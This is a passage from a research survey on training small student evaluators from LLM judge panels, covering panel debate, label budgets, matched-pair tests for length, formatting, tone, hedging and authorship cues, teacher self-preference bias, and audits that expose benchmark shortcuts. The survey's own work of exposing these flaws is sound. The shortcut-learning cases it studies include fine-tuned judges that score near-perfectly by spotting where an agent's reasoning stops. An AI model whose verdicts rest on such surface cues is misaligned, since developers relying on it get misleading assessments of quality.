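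A direct test would be to change the discussion, for example by replacing a speaker's correct objection with a false one, and see whether the verdict changes too. Qian and colleagues report no such test, but they did test one kind of irrelevant change, swapping the order of the two answers. The student preferred the same answer after the swap on 83% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 79% for Skywork-Critic, a judge with 70 billion parameters. On RewardBench the two did about equally well. Qian and colleagues credit the panel format, but they didn't run the swap on the label-only student, which would have shown whether the format made the difference.

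### How much discussion improves the teacher

Discussion mostly seems to make little difference to the quality of the panel's own verdicts. A large improvement would be a reason to hold one regardless of what the student learns from the text.

*JudgePanel*'s panel follows the procedure in *CollabEval*, which Qian and colleagues tested against single models on news summaries. *CollabEval*'s panel was more accurate than the best single model they list for each of three qualities, by 1.8 points on relevance, 1.5 on coherence and 0.1 on fluency. On consistency with the source article, it was 7.7 points less accurate than Mistral Large alone.

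Wang and colleagues compare two versions of their jury to separate the effect of debate from the benefit of having several readers. In one, the jurors debate the faults they have found. In the other, a single model reads the solution and all the jurors' findings and merges them without debate. With five small and medium-sized open models, the best individual juror scored 65.4 on their measure of balanced accuracy, merging raised this to 79.3, and debate raised it to 80.8, so about nine-tenths of the improvement came without debate. Across four juries, debate added between 0.4 and 1.5 points to merging, and each score has a margin of error of roughly three points. For the jury of three copies of gpt-oss-120b, debate added two points and nearly doubled the cost, from $6.50 to $12.35.

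A jury also adds little when one member is far better than the rest. GPT-5.4 alone scored 83.9, and a jury that included it scored 84.4.

Discussion can make simple right-or-wrong verdicts less accurate. Laddha and colleagues had three small models judge an answer independently, then criticise one another and revise for up to five rounds. Every version of this debate was less accurate than its best member working alone, and the three versions they describe lost between 0.7 and 3.3 points. Voting without debate helped little, because the strongest judges made mostly the same mistakes. The best jury of three scored 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single judge.

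Their explanation is that a verdict of right or wrong gives the models little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread to a model that had been correct. Wang and colleagues' jurors had more to discuss because each could point to a specific step the others had missed. This suggests discussion helps most when jurors find different things, though the two studies also differ in their models, tasks and rules.

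*JudgePanel* found that discussion helped the student more than any other addition to the training data. This is compatible with the results above because human labels had already fixed the verdicts in that study, so adding discussion could change only the text. Discussion may be worth generating for the arguments it records, even when it doesn't improve the panel's verdicts.

If so, a panel may be an expensive way to get them. One strong model could write a three-sided discussion in a single call, much as *JudgePanel*'s student does when it judges. Qian and colleagues didn't compare their panel traces with simulated ones, so the student may benefit from the discussion format and not from the use of several different models to produce it.

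### Throwing the discussion away

Some developers run a discussion and keep only its result. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) wanted a small model to write better Chinese greetings for festivals and other occasions. They built a panel of agents to review the greetings. One agent finds examples of popular greetings, one argues for the greeting under review and another argues against it. A judge weighs the arguments, and a final agent checks the judge's reasoning and can overrule the judge.

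The panel produced 7,896 pairs of greetings from 10,000 user requests, each pair with one preferred and one rejected greeting. Wei and colleagues trained a score-only reward model on these pairs with the standard preference loss, then used its scores to train the greeting writer.

The panel's accuracy depended heavily on the arguments. Wei and colleagues labelled 2,000 greetings good or bad according to how often users clicked on and copied them, and the full panel judged 87.6% of them correctly. Without the agent that argues in favour, the panel recognised only 7% of the good greetings, and without the agent that argues against, it accepted every greeting. The reward model's training pairs recorded only which greeting had won, not the arguments.

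Human evaluators rated 86.2% of the greetings for ordinary occasions as acceptable after supervised training alone, and 91.2% after further training with the reward model. When Wei and colleagues started from the same supervised model but used a prompted language-model judge for the rewards, the figure was 90.2%. Without the supervised stage, training with the judge raised the figure to 92.4%, while training with the reward model failed to converge.

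Verdicts from a panel can therefore be useful without their reasons, at least when the student's job is to improve short greetings. This task is relatively easy for a student trained only on scores, because language quality and creativity make up 60% of the marks and much of what would be a surface cue in mathematics is legitimate evidence here. The results don't show whether the panel was worth the extra computation, because Wei and colleagues didn't train a second reward model on a single model's preferences.

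*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) compares verdicts and reasons more directly, though with a single strong model as the teacher. Claude Opus 4.1 gave each short story by Qwen3-8B a long critique and a score. Ye and Benton trained another copy of Qwen3-8B to grade like Opus and used its scores to train the story writer. They then used Opus to check whether the stories had improved.

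Training the writer directly on Opus's scores raised its marks by 39 points out of 100. Replacing Opus with a student trained on its full gradings produced the same gain when the student started with 20,000 gradings and received 10,000 more at each update. With 3,000 gradings at the start and 1,500 more at each update, the writer made about 80% of that gain. Another student received the larger amount of data but learned only from Opus's scores. With that student, the writer's stories began to get worse in Opus's judgment within 200 training steps after every update.

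Ye and Benton also tried keeping the critiques and discarding the scores. They showed the small model a story with Opus's critique and had it write its own grading. After removing gradings that mentioned the critique, they trained the model to produce the rest from the story alone. This worked as well as training on the full gradings with the same number of stories, so in this case the model needed Opus's reasons but not its scores.

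This comparison has the same weakness as the one in *JudgePanel*. The students trained on text also write before they score, and the score-only student doesn't, so the experiment can't show whether a difference between them comes from learning from reasons or from writing them out before scoring. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

### Dividing a budget between careful and cheap labels

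A developer can also buy a few verdicts from the panel and many from a single model. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this trade-off on ordinary language tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence plausibly completes a story. They priced a correct label at $1 and a label from a small, error-prone model at $0.10. They trained Llama-3 8B on the cheap labels first, then on the correct ones.

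With a budget of $64 or less, buying only cheap labels worked best. Between $256 and $512, a mixture of cheap and correct labels worked best, with most of them cheap. From about $1,000, correct labels alone worked best, because the budget could buy enough of them for the model to learn the task. Larger models needed fewer examples, so these thresholds were lower for them.

The price ratio is realistic for a panel like Wang and colleagues' jury, which makes about eleven calls for every call a single judge makes. By this guide, a developer who can afford several thousand panel verdicts should not mix cheap ones in with them, and one who can afford only a few hundred should train on cheap verdicts first.

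But Mallen and Belrose measured accuracy on test items much like the training items, where a shortcut does not lower the score. Random mistakes in cheap labels tend to average out as the number of labels grows, but if a single judge consistently prefers long answers, more of its verdicts teach the student that preference more precisely. For a distilled evaluator, the type of error in the cheap labels therefore matters at least as much as the number of errors.

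The most useful panel verdicts for training the student are on pairs where the cue points the wrong way, and these can be rare. Suppose the longer answer wins 90% of the time and the developer can afford 2,000 panel verdicts. If the pairs are chosen at random, the shorter answer will win in about 200 of them. The developer could instead spend half the money on having a single judge screen 10,000 pairs, then send the panel 1,000 in which that judge preferred the shorter answer. If the single judge is right about half of those, the panel confirms 500. This method misses pairs in which length misled the single judge, and those may be the most useful ones.

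The evidence that careful selection helps is mixed. When Mallen and Belrose used the expensive labels on the items the model was least certain about, accuracy rose from 77% to 79% at a budget of about $250 but didn't change at about $1,000. Ye and Benton tried choosing stories on which the small grader was inconsistent or disagreed most with Opus. Neither method beat random selection, but they were choosing only five or ten examples for a prompt, not a training set.

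A few hundred panel traces may be enough to adapt a trained student to a new subject area. Qian and colleagues briefly trained their finished student on 200 to 500 more traces from data related to each benchmark. Its score rose from 91.3% to 93.3% on RewardBench and from 87.5% to 90.0% on RM-Bench, with little further gain beyond 500 traces. They chose the extra data to resemble each test, so the result is an estimate of how much it helps to know in advance what the student will judge.

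The developer also has to reserve some of the panel's verdicts for testing. If the developer sets aside 200 random pairs and the shorter answer wins in 20 of them, a measured agreement of 80% on those 20 has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. Reducing the margin to about 6 points takes 200 such pairs, which means some 2,000 panel verdicts if the developer draws pairs at random, as many as the whole training budget in the example above.

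## Measuring the effect of length, style and confident phrasing

A matched pair isolates a surface cue, such as length, by comparing two versions of one answer that have the same content and differ only in that cue. Testing for a length shortcut by collecting pairs in which the shorter answer wins is expensive, and it is imprecise because answers by different models differ in much more than length.

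In the shirt example, one version could state that the shirts dry side by side, so 20 of them also take four hours. The other could begin the same sentence with "I'm not completely sure, but". The developer has the student compare each version with the same competing answer and checks whether the winner changes. If it does, the cause is either the hedge or chance.

Nearly all the available measurements concern evaluators that learned from preference data or from one strong model, not from a panel.

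### Building matched pairs

When a language model lengthens an answer, it may also smooth the wording or add a fact. To deal with this, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) has a model rewrite an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. The paper compares the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

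In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use fixed rules instead of free rewriting to neutralise formatting, wordiness, tone and stock phrases, and keep only versions that stay close to the original. In mathematics and code, edits must preserve elements such as numbers. They acknowledge that some edits may still remove useful information, so it is worth having a person read at least a sample.

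Verdicts also change for reasons unrelated to the cue. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent every unedited prompt twice and calculated

excess = share of verdicts changed by the edit − share changed by simple repetition

Eight one-pass judges, including Jev and Kev, and seven judges that write a short explanation first each received 13,251 edited prompts. In eight of eleven tests, the typical one-pass judge changed a smaller share of its verdicts than the typical 2026 language-model judge. After subtracting the changes expected by chance, it was steadier in only three, because one-pass judges almost never change a verdict by chance.

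Repeating a prompt doesn't show how adding any text at all affects verdicts, so a neutral edit is needed as a second control. Lukassen and colleagues added notes that gave one of the AI assistants an identity, such as "refugee" or "female". These notes changed about 3 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, but a note calling the assistant a software engineer changed about 4, so the first result doesn't by itself show prejudice. When testing length or tone, the equivalent control is a paraphrase that leaves that feature unchanged.

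The cue also has to appear on the better answer in some pairs and on the worse answer in others. When Lukassen and colleagues attached invented citations to the worse answer, the typical one-pass judge's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%. When they attached them to the better answer, it fell to 41%. The judges penalized the citations in both cases, but a developer who tested citations only on the worse answers would have concluded that they did not reduce accuracy.

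Finally, the test set should include close decisions. In most of the tests, edits changed 30% of the verdicts that one-pass judges had given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90%. A set of easy pairs would therefore make most cues look harmless. The developer can also record how far the student's score moves when the verdict stays the same. For several cues, the typical one-pass judge's probability moved by more than 10 points on 19–24% of prompts without changing the winner.

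### Length

Longer answers are often better because they can cover more of a question. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) separated length from correctness by using school mathematics problems, where padding doesn't make an answer more correct. For each problem, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). They then measured how often five score-only evaluators preferred each correct version to the wrong answer.

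Length affected all five evaluators, but not in the same direction. The oldest, built on the DeBERTa model, did no better than chance at normal lengths and chose the correct answer much more often when that answer was padded. Several newer evaluators did worse when the correct answer was padded, and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a long right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think the curation overcorrected.

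On ordinary chat questions, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that evaluators mildly preferred padding, choosing the longer version 60.1% of the time. The models that might serve as teachers differ in this preference. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five prompted judges on padded answers. Three preferred the padded version, Claude preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. When the shorter answer was missing real content, all five chose the complete one in 88–100% of cases.

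A developer therefore can't assume that a student's length shortcut favours long answers. A useful test includes both padded answers and answers with something missing, because if a student doesn't rely on length, padding shouldn't change its scores but omissions should lower them.

### Formatting and tone

Lists produce a much larger preference than padding. Evaluators in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but the four score-only evaluators disagreed with the majority of three human judges on only about 15% of these pairs. In a sample of those four evaluators' training data, annotators had picked the formatted answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was formatted. A student that favors lists may simply have learned a preference that its users share.

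The evaluators' judgments about jargon are harder to justify. Annotators had picked the answer with more jargon only 54.4% of the time, but the evaluators disagreed with people on more than half of the matched pairs. They did equally badly on vagueness, where one version makes many general claims and the other makes a few specific ones.

These disagreement rates exaggerate the problem somewhat. The two versions have the same content, so many choices are nearly random, and a model and a person who both chose at random would disagree on half the pairs. Comparing how often each side prefers the version with the cue is safer. By that measure, evaluators and people differed by about 20 percentage points on average across the study's five cues (length, lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery). Each cue had only 100 human-judged pairs.

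Emotional tone had the strongest effect that Lukassen and colleagues found. They used pairs of correct answers in which one was clearer and more coherent. When they rewrote the clearer answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical one-pass judge's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The judges that write explanations had the same weakness. Good answers in training data are probably seldom emotional, so tone may be a reliable cue there. But an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear, which is a legitimate reason to mark it down. They had no versions that changed the tone while holding clarity constant, so some of the drop may be sound judgment.

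### Confident and hedged wording

A model's hedged answers are often less likely to be right, so hedging is some evidence of error, but annotators may penalize it too heavily. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews research in which preference annotators marked down expressions of uncertainty and raters missed more factual errors in assertive text. Evaluators trained on such labels can learn to reward confidence whether or not the answer is correct.

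Fein and colleagues measured the effect of confident phrasing by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before one answer and comparing it with an answer stated plainly. Hedging the correct answer lowered the evaluators' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five evaluators preferred the plainly stated one, although a hedged mistake is more useful to the reader than a confident one.

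*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark for the same problem in prompted judges, which could serve as teachers. GPT-4o edited answers to include common expressions of certainty or doubt, and people checked the edits and corrected any errors. The judges also saw a reference answer. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers when they were neutral, 91.2% when they sounded confident and 73.7% when they were hedged. For Llama-3-8B, a small model, hedging lowered the acceptance rate from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception and accepted slightly more of the hedged answers.

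In this test, most judges penalised expressions of doubt and did not reward explicit confidence. The penalty can be large enough to reverse a ranking. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5's in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the experimenters added hedges to GPT-4o's answers.

Phrasing barely affected the human judges in the EMBER study, whose accuracy was 87.3% on neutral and confident answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. Their task differed from the one in the research on annotators, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. EMBER's judges had a reference answer and only had to decide whether each answer was correct. Annotators who create preference data usually choose the better answer overall, often without a reference, so tone can influence them more.

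Hedging also adds words, so a student that gives longer answers lower scores may appear to penalize doubt. The neutral version should therefore contain a phrase of about the same length that expresses no doubt.

### Claimed authorship and popularity

A strong model's answers are usually better than a weak model's, so a model's name would be useful evidence if it were reliable. Lukassen and colleagues replaced the labels "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with model names, for example attributing the worse answer to GPT-5.6 and the better one to Llama-2-7B. They call a judge biased only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its excess lies above 5 verdicts in 100. By that standard, the names biased three of the eight one-pass judges. A false claim that most people preferred the worse answer biased five, and a claimed majority of 90% had more influence than one of 60%. None of the five language-model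 judges from 2026 counted as biased by either cue.

Developers can remove names and popularity claims before the student sees an answer. Removing an author's writing style is much harder.

### Separating inherited cues from added ones

A student that marks down hedged answers may be copying its panel, in which case the developer needs to correct the panel or its verdicts. If only the student marks them down, the cause lies in the training or in what the student can check. Running the student and the panel on the same matched pairs distinguishes the two cases.

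Suppose, to take an invented example, that 200 matched pairs differ only in hedging. The panel changes its verdict on 12 of them (6%) and the student on 42 (21%), so the student adds 15 points. If the two rates are treated as independent, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 / 200 + 0.21 × 0.79 / 200) ≈ 6.5 points

The two rates aren't independent, because both judges saw the same pairs. The overlap between their changes affects both the margin of error and how many of the student's changes count as inherited. If the panel's 12 changes are all among the student's 42, the student inherited 12 and added 30, and the margin of error shrinks to about 5 points. If there is no overlap, the student inherited none and added all 42, although the difference between the rates is still 15 points. The developer should therefore count which pairs changed for both judges, and in which direction.

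The student may also be less stable in general. Suppose neutral paraphrases change 2% of the panel's verdicts and 9% of the student's. Hedging then accounts for 4 points of the panel's changes and 12 of the student's. The student's extra sensitivity to hedging is only 8 points, with a margin of about 8, so 200 pairs are too few to be sure it exists. With 800 pairs, the margin would be about 4. That requires 2,400 panel verdicts, because the panel must judge three versions of each answer, but they would cost only about $150 at the price of Wang and colleagues' jury.

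The closest published comparison is between students and their base model, rather than their teacher. Two of the one-pass judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B. Beyond chance, a false claim about majority opinion changed 6% of Qwen's verdicts, but 26% and 27% of theirs. Qwen wrote an explanation before deciding and the other two didn't, so the difference could come from the additional training, the missing explanation or the way the judges return a verdict.

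Bharadwaj and colleagues also found signs of amplification. Across their matched pairs, the cues correlated slightly negatively with human preferences (−0.12) but clearly positively with the verdicts of a strong score-only evaluator (+0.36). The people who judged these pairs had not labelled the evaluator's training data, so this only roughly compares a student with its teacher.

Research on distillation outside judging has found mixed results on whether students amplify their teachers' biases. *TabAgent* (2026) replaced an AI agent's shortlisting component with a cheaper classifier trained on that component's decisions. The classifier reproduced the component's biases without amplifying them. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025), students sometimes amplified a bias that remained in the teacher. They generally agreed with the teacher on familiar data but often diverged from it on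 shifted data. Agreement was higher when the two models were closer in size, so a student much smaller than its panel is probably at greater risk of adding cues of its own.

### When students favour the teacher's own answers

Language models tend to favour their own answers when they judge. If the training pairs include the teacher's answers, its verdicts and reasons can pass this preference on to the student. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the result teacher preference bias. It occurs when the student chooses the teacher's answer much more often than that answer is actually better.

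In one experiment, two copies of the open model Mistral-7B learned from judgments of the same pairs of answers, one from GPT-4's judgments and the other from GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Both students learned to write feedback before giving a verdict. The main test was a filtered version of OffsetBias, a benchmark in which GPT-4 wrote the worse answers, following instructions to drift off topic, include errors or leave things out, and other models wrote the better ones. The student trained on GPT-4's judgments chose the better answer only 18.2% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the one trained on GPT-3.5's. The GPT-4 student was slightly more accurate on ordinary benchmarks, so anyone choosing by those scores would have picked the more biased student.

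To test whether the bias came from the verdicts or the feedback, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment using only pairs on which the two teachers gave the same verdict. The gap between the students shrank from 8.7 points to 5.0, which suggests that both contribute. With a second training set, however, the gap grew from 6.1 points to 7.3. The evidence that feedback transmits the bias is fairly consistent, but the evidence that verdicts also do comes from only one of the two datasets.

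Individual cases suggest how the feedback might do it. GPT-4's feedback often praised depth, citations and informativeness, which are common in its own answers. The student learned to praise them too, and overlooked that an answer was off topic.

The test doesn't fully separate a preference for GPT-4's writing from a preference for detailed, fluent answers in general. Even before any training as a judge, Mistral-7B was right only 32.2% of the time, well below chance. Neither of the main comparisons includes GPT-4 as a judge, so they can't show how much of the bias the student inherited and how much it added. A cleaner test would rewrite one answer in the styles of GPT-4 and another model, then have both teacher and student judge the two versions.

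Liu and colleagues propose a three-stage remedy that adds a cheaper model, the assistant, which doesn't share the teacher's preference for its own answers.

1. The assistant judges the same training pairs as the teacher. Pairs on which they agree are used to train an auxiliary model, which then measures how clearly the answer labelled better, y⁺, beats the other, y⁻, in every training pair:

   t = ln( M(y⁺) / M₀(y⁺) ) − ln( M(y⁻) / M₀(y⁻) )

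Here M is the probability that the auxiliary model gives an answer, and M₀ is the probability from a reference model. The method drops pairs with t below a threshold, since their labels are more likely to be wrong or biased. The assistant then lists the serious flaws in both answers and rewrites the teacher's feedback to account for them. The student trains on the remaining pairs with the revised feedback.

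The results below are percentages of correct verdicts.

| Source of the student's training data | OffsetBias (filtered) | MT-Bench | JudgeLM | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Mistral-7B) | 32.2 | 57.1 | 61.6 | 83.5 |
| GPT-4 | 18.2 | 70.0 | 76.0 | 96.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.9 | 69.5 | 73.5 | 93.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 91.5 |
| GPT-4, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as assistant | 39.1 | 71.5 | 79.2 | 94.7 |
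| GPT-4, with Qwen2.5-7B as assistant | 37.3 | 71.6 | 77.7 | 94.5 |

With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, accuracy on OffsetBias more than doubled. Revising the feedback alone raised it to 33.5%, and filtering the labels alone to 27.4%. Accuracy on the ordinary benchmarks changed little or improved, apart from a small loss on RewardBench.

The student distilled from Qwen2.5-7B alone scored 36.0% on OffsetBias, nearly as much as the student distilled from GPT-4 with Qwen as the assistant. Replacing GPT-4 with Qwen would therefore have removed almost as much of the bias as combining them. The combination was more accurate than Qwen alone on most of the ordinary benchmarks, including by three points on RewardBench.

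The method's results also depend on the threshold. With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, a threshold of 5 gave 39.1%, while thresholds of 0 and 10 gave 27.7% and 23.9%. Liu and colleagues compared thresholds on the same benchmarks they reported results on, so the best figure is probably somewhat optimistic. Even the best student chose GPT-4's deliberately flawed answer in about six pairs out of ten.

Students of a panel may be less exposed to their teachers' preference for their own answers if the panel mixes model families, because each member's preference affects only one vote. A panel of three copies of one model, like Wang and colleagues' jury, lacks this protection. This is a guess, since Liu and colleagues used only single teachers.

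Many evaluators trained on preference data seem to have a mild preference for particular writing styles. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of each of ten language models, relative to the others, and correlated this with the scores from their five evaluators. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. The answers weren't matched pairs, so part of the correlation may reflect real differences in quality.

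### Whether reasoning first helps

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning before the verdict helps a judge resist cues. They used Qwen3-4B, a small open model that can answer with or without reasoning. On average, reasoning made its verdicts more consistent under every kind of cue. Reasoning raised consistency from 73.9% to 83.5% when the worse answer was padded, and from 86.6% to 91.8% when the cue was a false claim about majority opinion.

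Much of this gain may come from reasoning making the judge more consistent in general. Jayarao and colleagues also added an irrelevant note about an assistant volunteering at an animal shelter, which can serve as a rough control. On the two categories of question used in the padding test, the judge's consistency with this note was 84.3% without reasoning and 92.8% with reasoning. Padding lowered consistency by 10.4 points more than the note did without reasoning, and by 9.4 points more with reasoning. By this estimate, reasoning made the judge more consistent overall but hardly reduced the specific effect of padding. The comparison is imperfect because the padding test used only questions with checkable answers.

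Reasoning can increase the effect of a cue. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two answers sound more assertive and compared three judge prompts. A chain-of-thought prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, shifted the verdict probability towards the cue by 8–14 points, compared with 4–11 for the ordinary prompt. A third prompt kept the shift to 2 points or less. Reasoning that begins by praising an answer's authority may lead the judge to the wrong verdict, so the content of the reasoning matters as well as its presence.

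Lukassen and colleagues also found mixed results. The five 2026 judges that wrote explanations were much less sensitive than one-pass judges to the order of the answers and to claims about popularity, but about as sensitive to emotional tone. All five penalised padding on the better answer, while only three of the eight one-pass judges did.

These were all judges prompted to reason, or models with and without a reasoning mode. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) provides the closest evidence on distilled students. It first trained judges on either labels alone or a teacher's written reasoning, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. The judge that started from labels alone ended up more biased. It explored valid lines of reasoning less effectively during reinforcement learning and continued to behave more like a direct classifier. Among the teachers, GPT-4o produced the reasoning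 that led to the least biased judge. The benefit of training on written reasoning fits the higher RM-Bench score of *JudgePanel*'s trace-trained student, although the teachers here were single models and the judges had further training to build on what they had copied.

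## Testing what the student's verdicts depend on

Developers can use matched pairs to test only the cues they have already thought of, and the results don't show how many of the student's ordinary verdicts a cue explains. In a fuller audit, the developer searches for unknown cues, measures how well they predict the panel's verdicts, varies them to see whether the student's verdicts change, and scores the student on items where the cues point to the wrong verdict. The evidence for these steps comes from models trained on human labels or on deliberately planted errors, not from students trained on a panel's verdicts.

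### Finding cues that nobody has named

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for shortcuts in text classifiers. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur in them. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for whether a sentence contains "never" or "no". The developer can then run the code on every example and count how often the pattern occurs with each label. The method keeps a pattern only if it is clearly more common with the same label in two separate parts of the data.

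Such a correlation doesn't show that a trained model uses the pattern. To test this, Ravuru and Srivastava first look at examples that contain the pattern but lack its usual label. If the model predicts that label more often on these examples than on examples without the pattern, it may be relying on the pattern. GPT-4o then edits the text to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning. If the model's probability for the usual label falls significantly after the edit, they count the pattern as a cause.

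They tried this on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, which they trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The search found ten patterns, including negation and words shared between the sentences. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten in the data, but neither model relied on it.

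In sentiment classification, the search found words that predicted the label well, but removing them made almost no difference in any of the 13 cases that Ravuru and Srivastava could test. People use those words to express a sentiment, and the edits kept the sentiment. A developer who treated every correlate of the panel's verdicts as a shortcut would therefore raise many false alarms.

A developer would audit a distilled judge this way by using the panel's verdicts as the labels and the student as the model under test. Ravuru and Srivastava have done only the discovery half for preference data. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers, they found that headings predicted the label on factual questions and that apologetic refusals predicted it on safety prompts, the latter with an odds ratio of 161. They ran this analysis without a target model, so it describes the benchmark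 and doesn't show that any evaluator uses these cues. An apologetic refusal may also be the right response to a dangerous request.

The method can't find a cue that is hard to write as code, such as a condescending tone. In RewardBench 2's prompts with precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns survived, which could mean that there was no cue or that code couldn't express it. In a check of 100 edits, 6 failed to keep the correct label. When several patterns occurred together, the editor usually removed them all, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each pattern.

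Other methods start from the evaluator instead of its training data. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identifies six candidate biases in a reward model, which are more specific than categories such as length or confidence. *BiasScope* (2026) uses language models to search for unknown biases in prompted judges.

### Predicting verdicts from part of the input

Once the developer has a list of candidate cues, they can use a restricted-input predictor to estimate how well a student could do with those cues alone. This is a simple model that sees only part of the input, such as the difference in length between two answers, or both answers without the question. A student could get the same cases right as this predictor without using the rest of the input.

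For example, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines benchmarks in which a judge reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and names the step that caused the failure. Finding that step should require comparing it with others. In one run, the agent writes that it has accounted for a book and can now put it in place. Only the earlier steps show that it never found the book.

Their main experiments use 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game about household tasks. The correct answers come from planted errors rather than from a panel. The benchmark's creators caused each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, so they knew which step was faulty.

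This procedure left an obvious cue to the faulty step. ALFAgent writes down its reasoning before it acts, but when the benchmark's software resumed a run after the planted error, the remaining steps contained no reasoning. The faulty step was therefore the last one with reasoning in 310 of the 311 runs, so a rule that picks this step is right 99.7% of the time without analyzing the text.

The wording of the faulty step was also a cue. Xu and Gao trained a classifier that scores each step separately, using only its words and word pairs, and picks the highest-scoring step. On tasks it hadn't trained on, it found the faulty step in all 311 runs. Deleting stock phrases such as "repetitive loop" reduced its accuracy only to 98.4%. In smolagents, another agent system, the reasoning continues to the end of almost every run, so where it stops reveals little about where the error is. The same kind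 of classifier still found 95.2% of the errors in its runs.

GPT-4.1, a general model not trained on the benchmark, found 58.8% of the errors in the ALFAgent runs. A judge could score 40 percentage points higher without comparing any two steps.

Xu and Gao's tests can't distinguish between two possible explanations for the classifier's success. The faulty step may state its mistake so plainly that a careful reader could spot it without the other steps, or its wording may carry traces of the planted instruction. Results from a predictor that sees two answers without the question are ambiguous in the same way, because it could be detecting a real contradiction within one of the answers. A predictor that sees only length is easier to interpret. A simple predictor's failure is only weak evidence that no cue exists, because a language model can detect patterns that word counts miss.

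### Moving the cue

A cue in the data is harmless if the student doesn't use it. To find out what judges learn from these labels, Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, to name the faulty step. They trained each model twice with different random seeds and tested the resulting four judges on unseen tasks. All four scored between 99.7% and 100%. The smaller model had scored 5.5% before training.

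Xu and Gao then left the error where it was and filled in the missing reasoning after it, so that the reasoning ran to the last step, step 30. In one version, they added the same generic sentence to every empty field. In the other, the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a sentence giving a purpose for each action, based on the task and the run so far. The model wasn't told which step was faulty. Human reviewers found no more than a minor wording problem in a sample of 72 passages.

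The table gives the percentage of faulty steps that each judge found.

| Judge | Original runs | Generic sentence after the error | Task-related text after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8 | 61.1 | 54.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2 | 54.7 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, before fine-tuning | 51.4 | 50.5 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned, first run | 99.7 | 86.5 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned, second run | 99.7 | 98.4 | 68.8 |
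| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned, first run | 100.0 | 70.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned, second run | 99.7 | 40.5 | 0.6 |

With the task-related text, the fine-tuned judges lost 31 to 99 points, while the general models, which had not been trained on the labels, lost at most 9.

The fine-tuned judges depended on where the reasoning stopped. Several controls count against the alternative explanation that the extra text confused them. Qwen3-8B lost only 4.5 points before fine-tuning, and the word-based classifier, which can't detect where the reasoning stops, lost 9. Xu and Gao also added the generic sentence to every step before the error, which left the end of the reasoning in place, and neither of the two fine-tuned judges they tested lost accuracy. Rewording the faulty step didn't lower those judges' accuracy either.

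They didn't simply pick the last step with reasoning, though. Xu and Gao measure how often a judge follows a cue with

Pr[ f(τ(X)) = c(τ(X)) | f(X) = c(X) and c(τ(X)) ≠ c(X) ]

where f is the judge, X is the run, c(X) is the step the cue points to and τ is the edit that moves the cue. In words, it is the share of answers that move with the cue, among runs where the judge originally picked the step the cue pointed to. A judge that always picked the last step with reasoning would score 100%. After the task-related edit, none of the fine-tuned judges scored above 8.4%.

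Their new mistakes all fell after the error, mostly near the end of the run. The two smaller judges chose step 29 in more than half of these cases. They had apparently learned something more complicated than the one-line rule, and it failed when the reasoning continued. A developer who measured only whether answers moved with the cue would have concluded that these judges didn't use it, so developers also need to measure the change in accuracy.

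The choice of edit also affects the result. The second Qwen3-8B judge lost 1.3 points with the generic sentence and 30.9 with the task-related text, so a developer who tried only the generic sentence would have missed most of the problem.

After the task-related edit, both fine-tuned Qwen3-8B judges still found more errors than GPT-4.1. They could have done so without learning to compare steps, because the wording cue was still there. The word-based classifier found 91% of the errors in the same edited runs.

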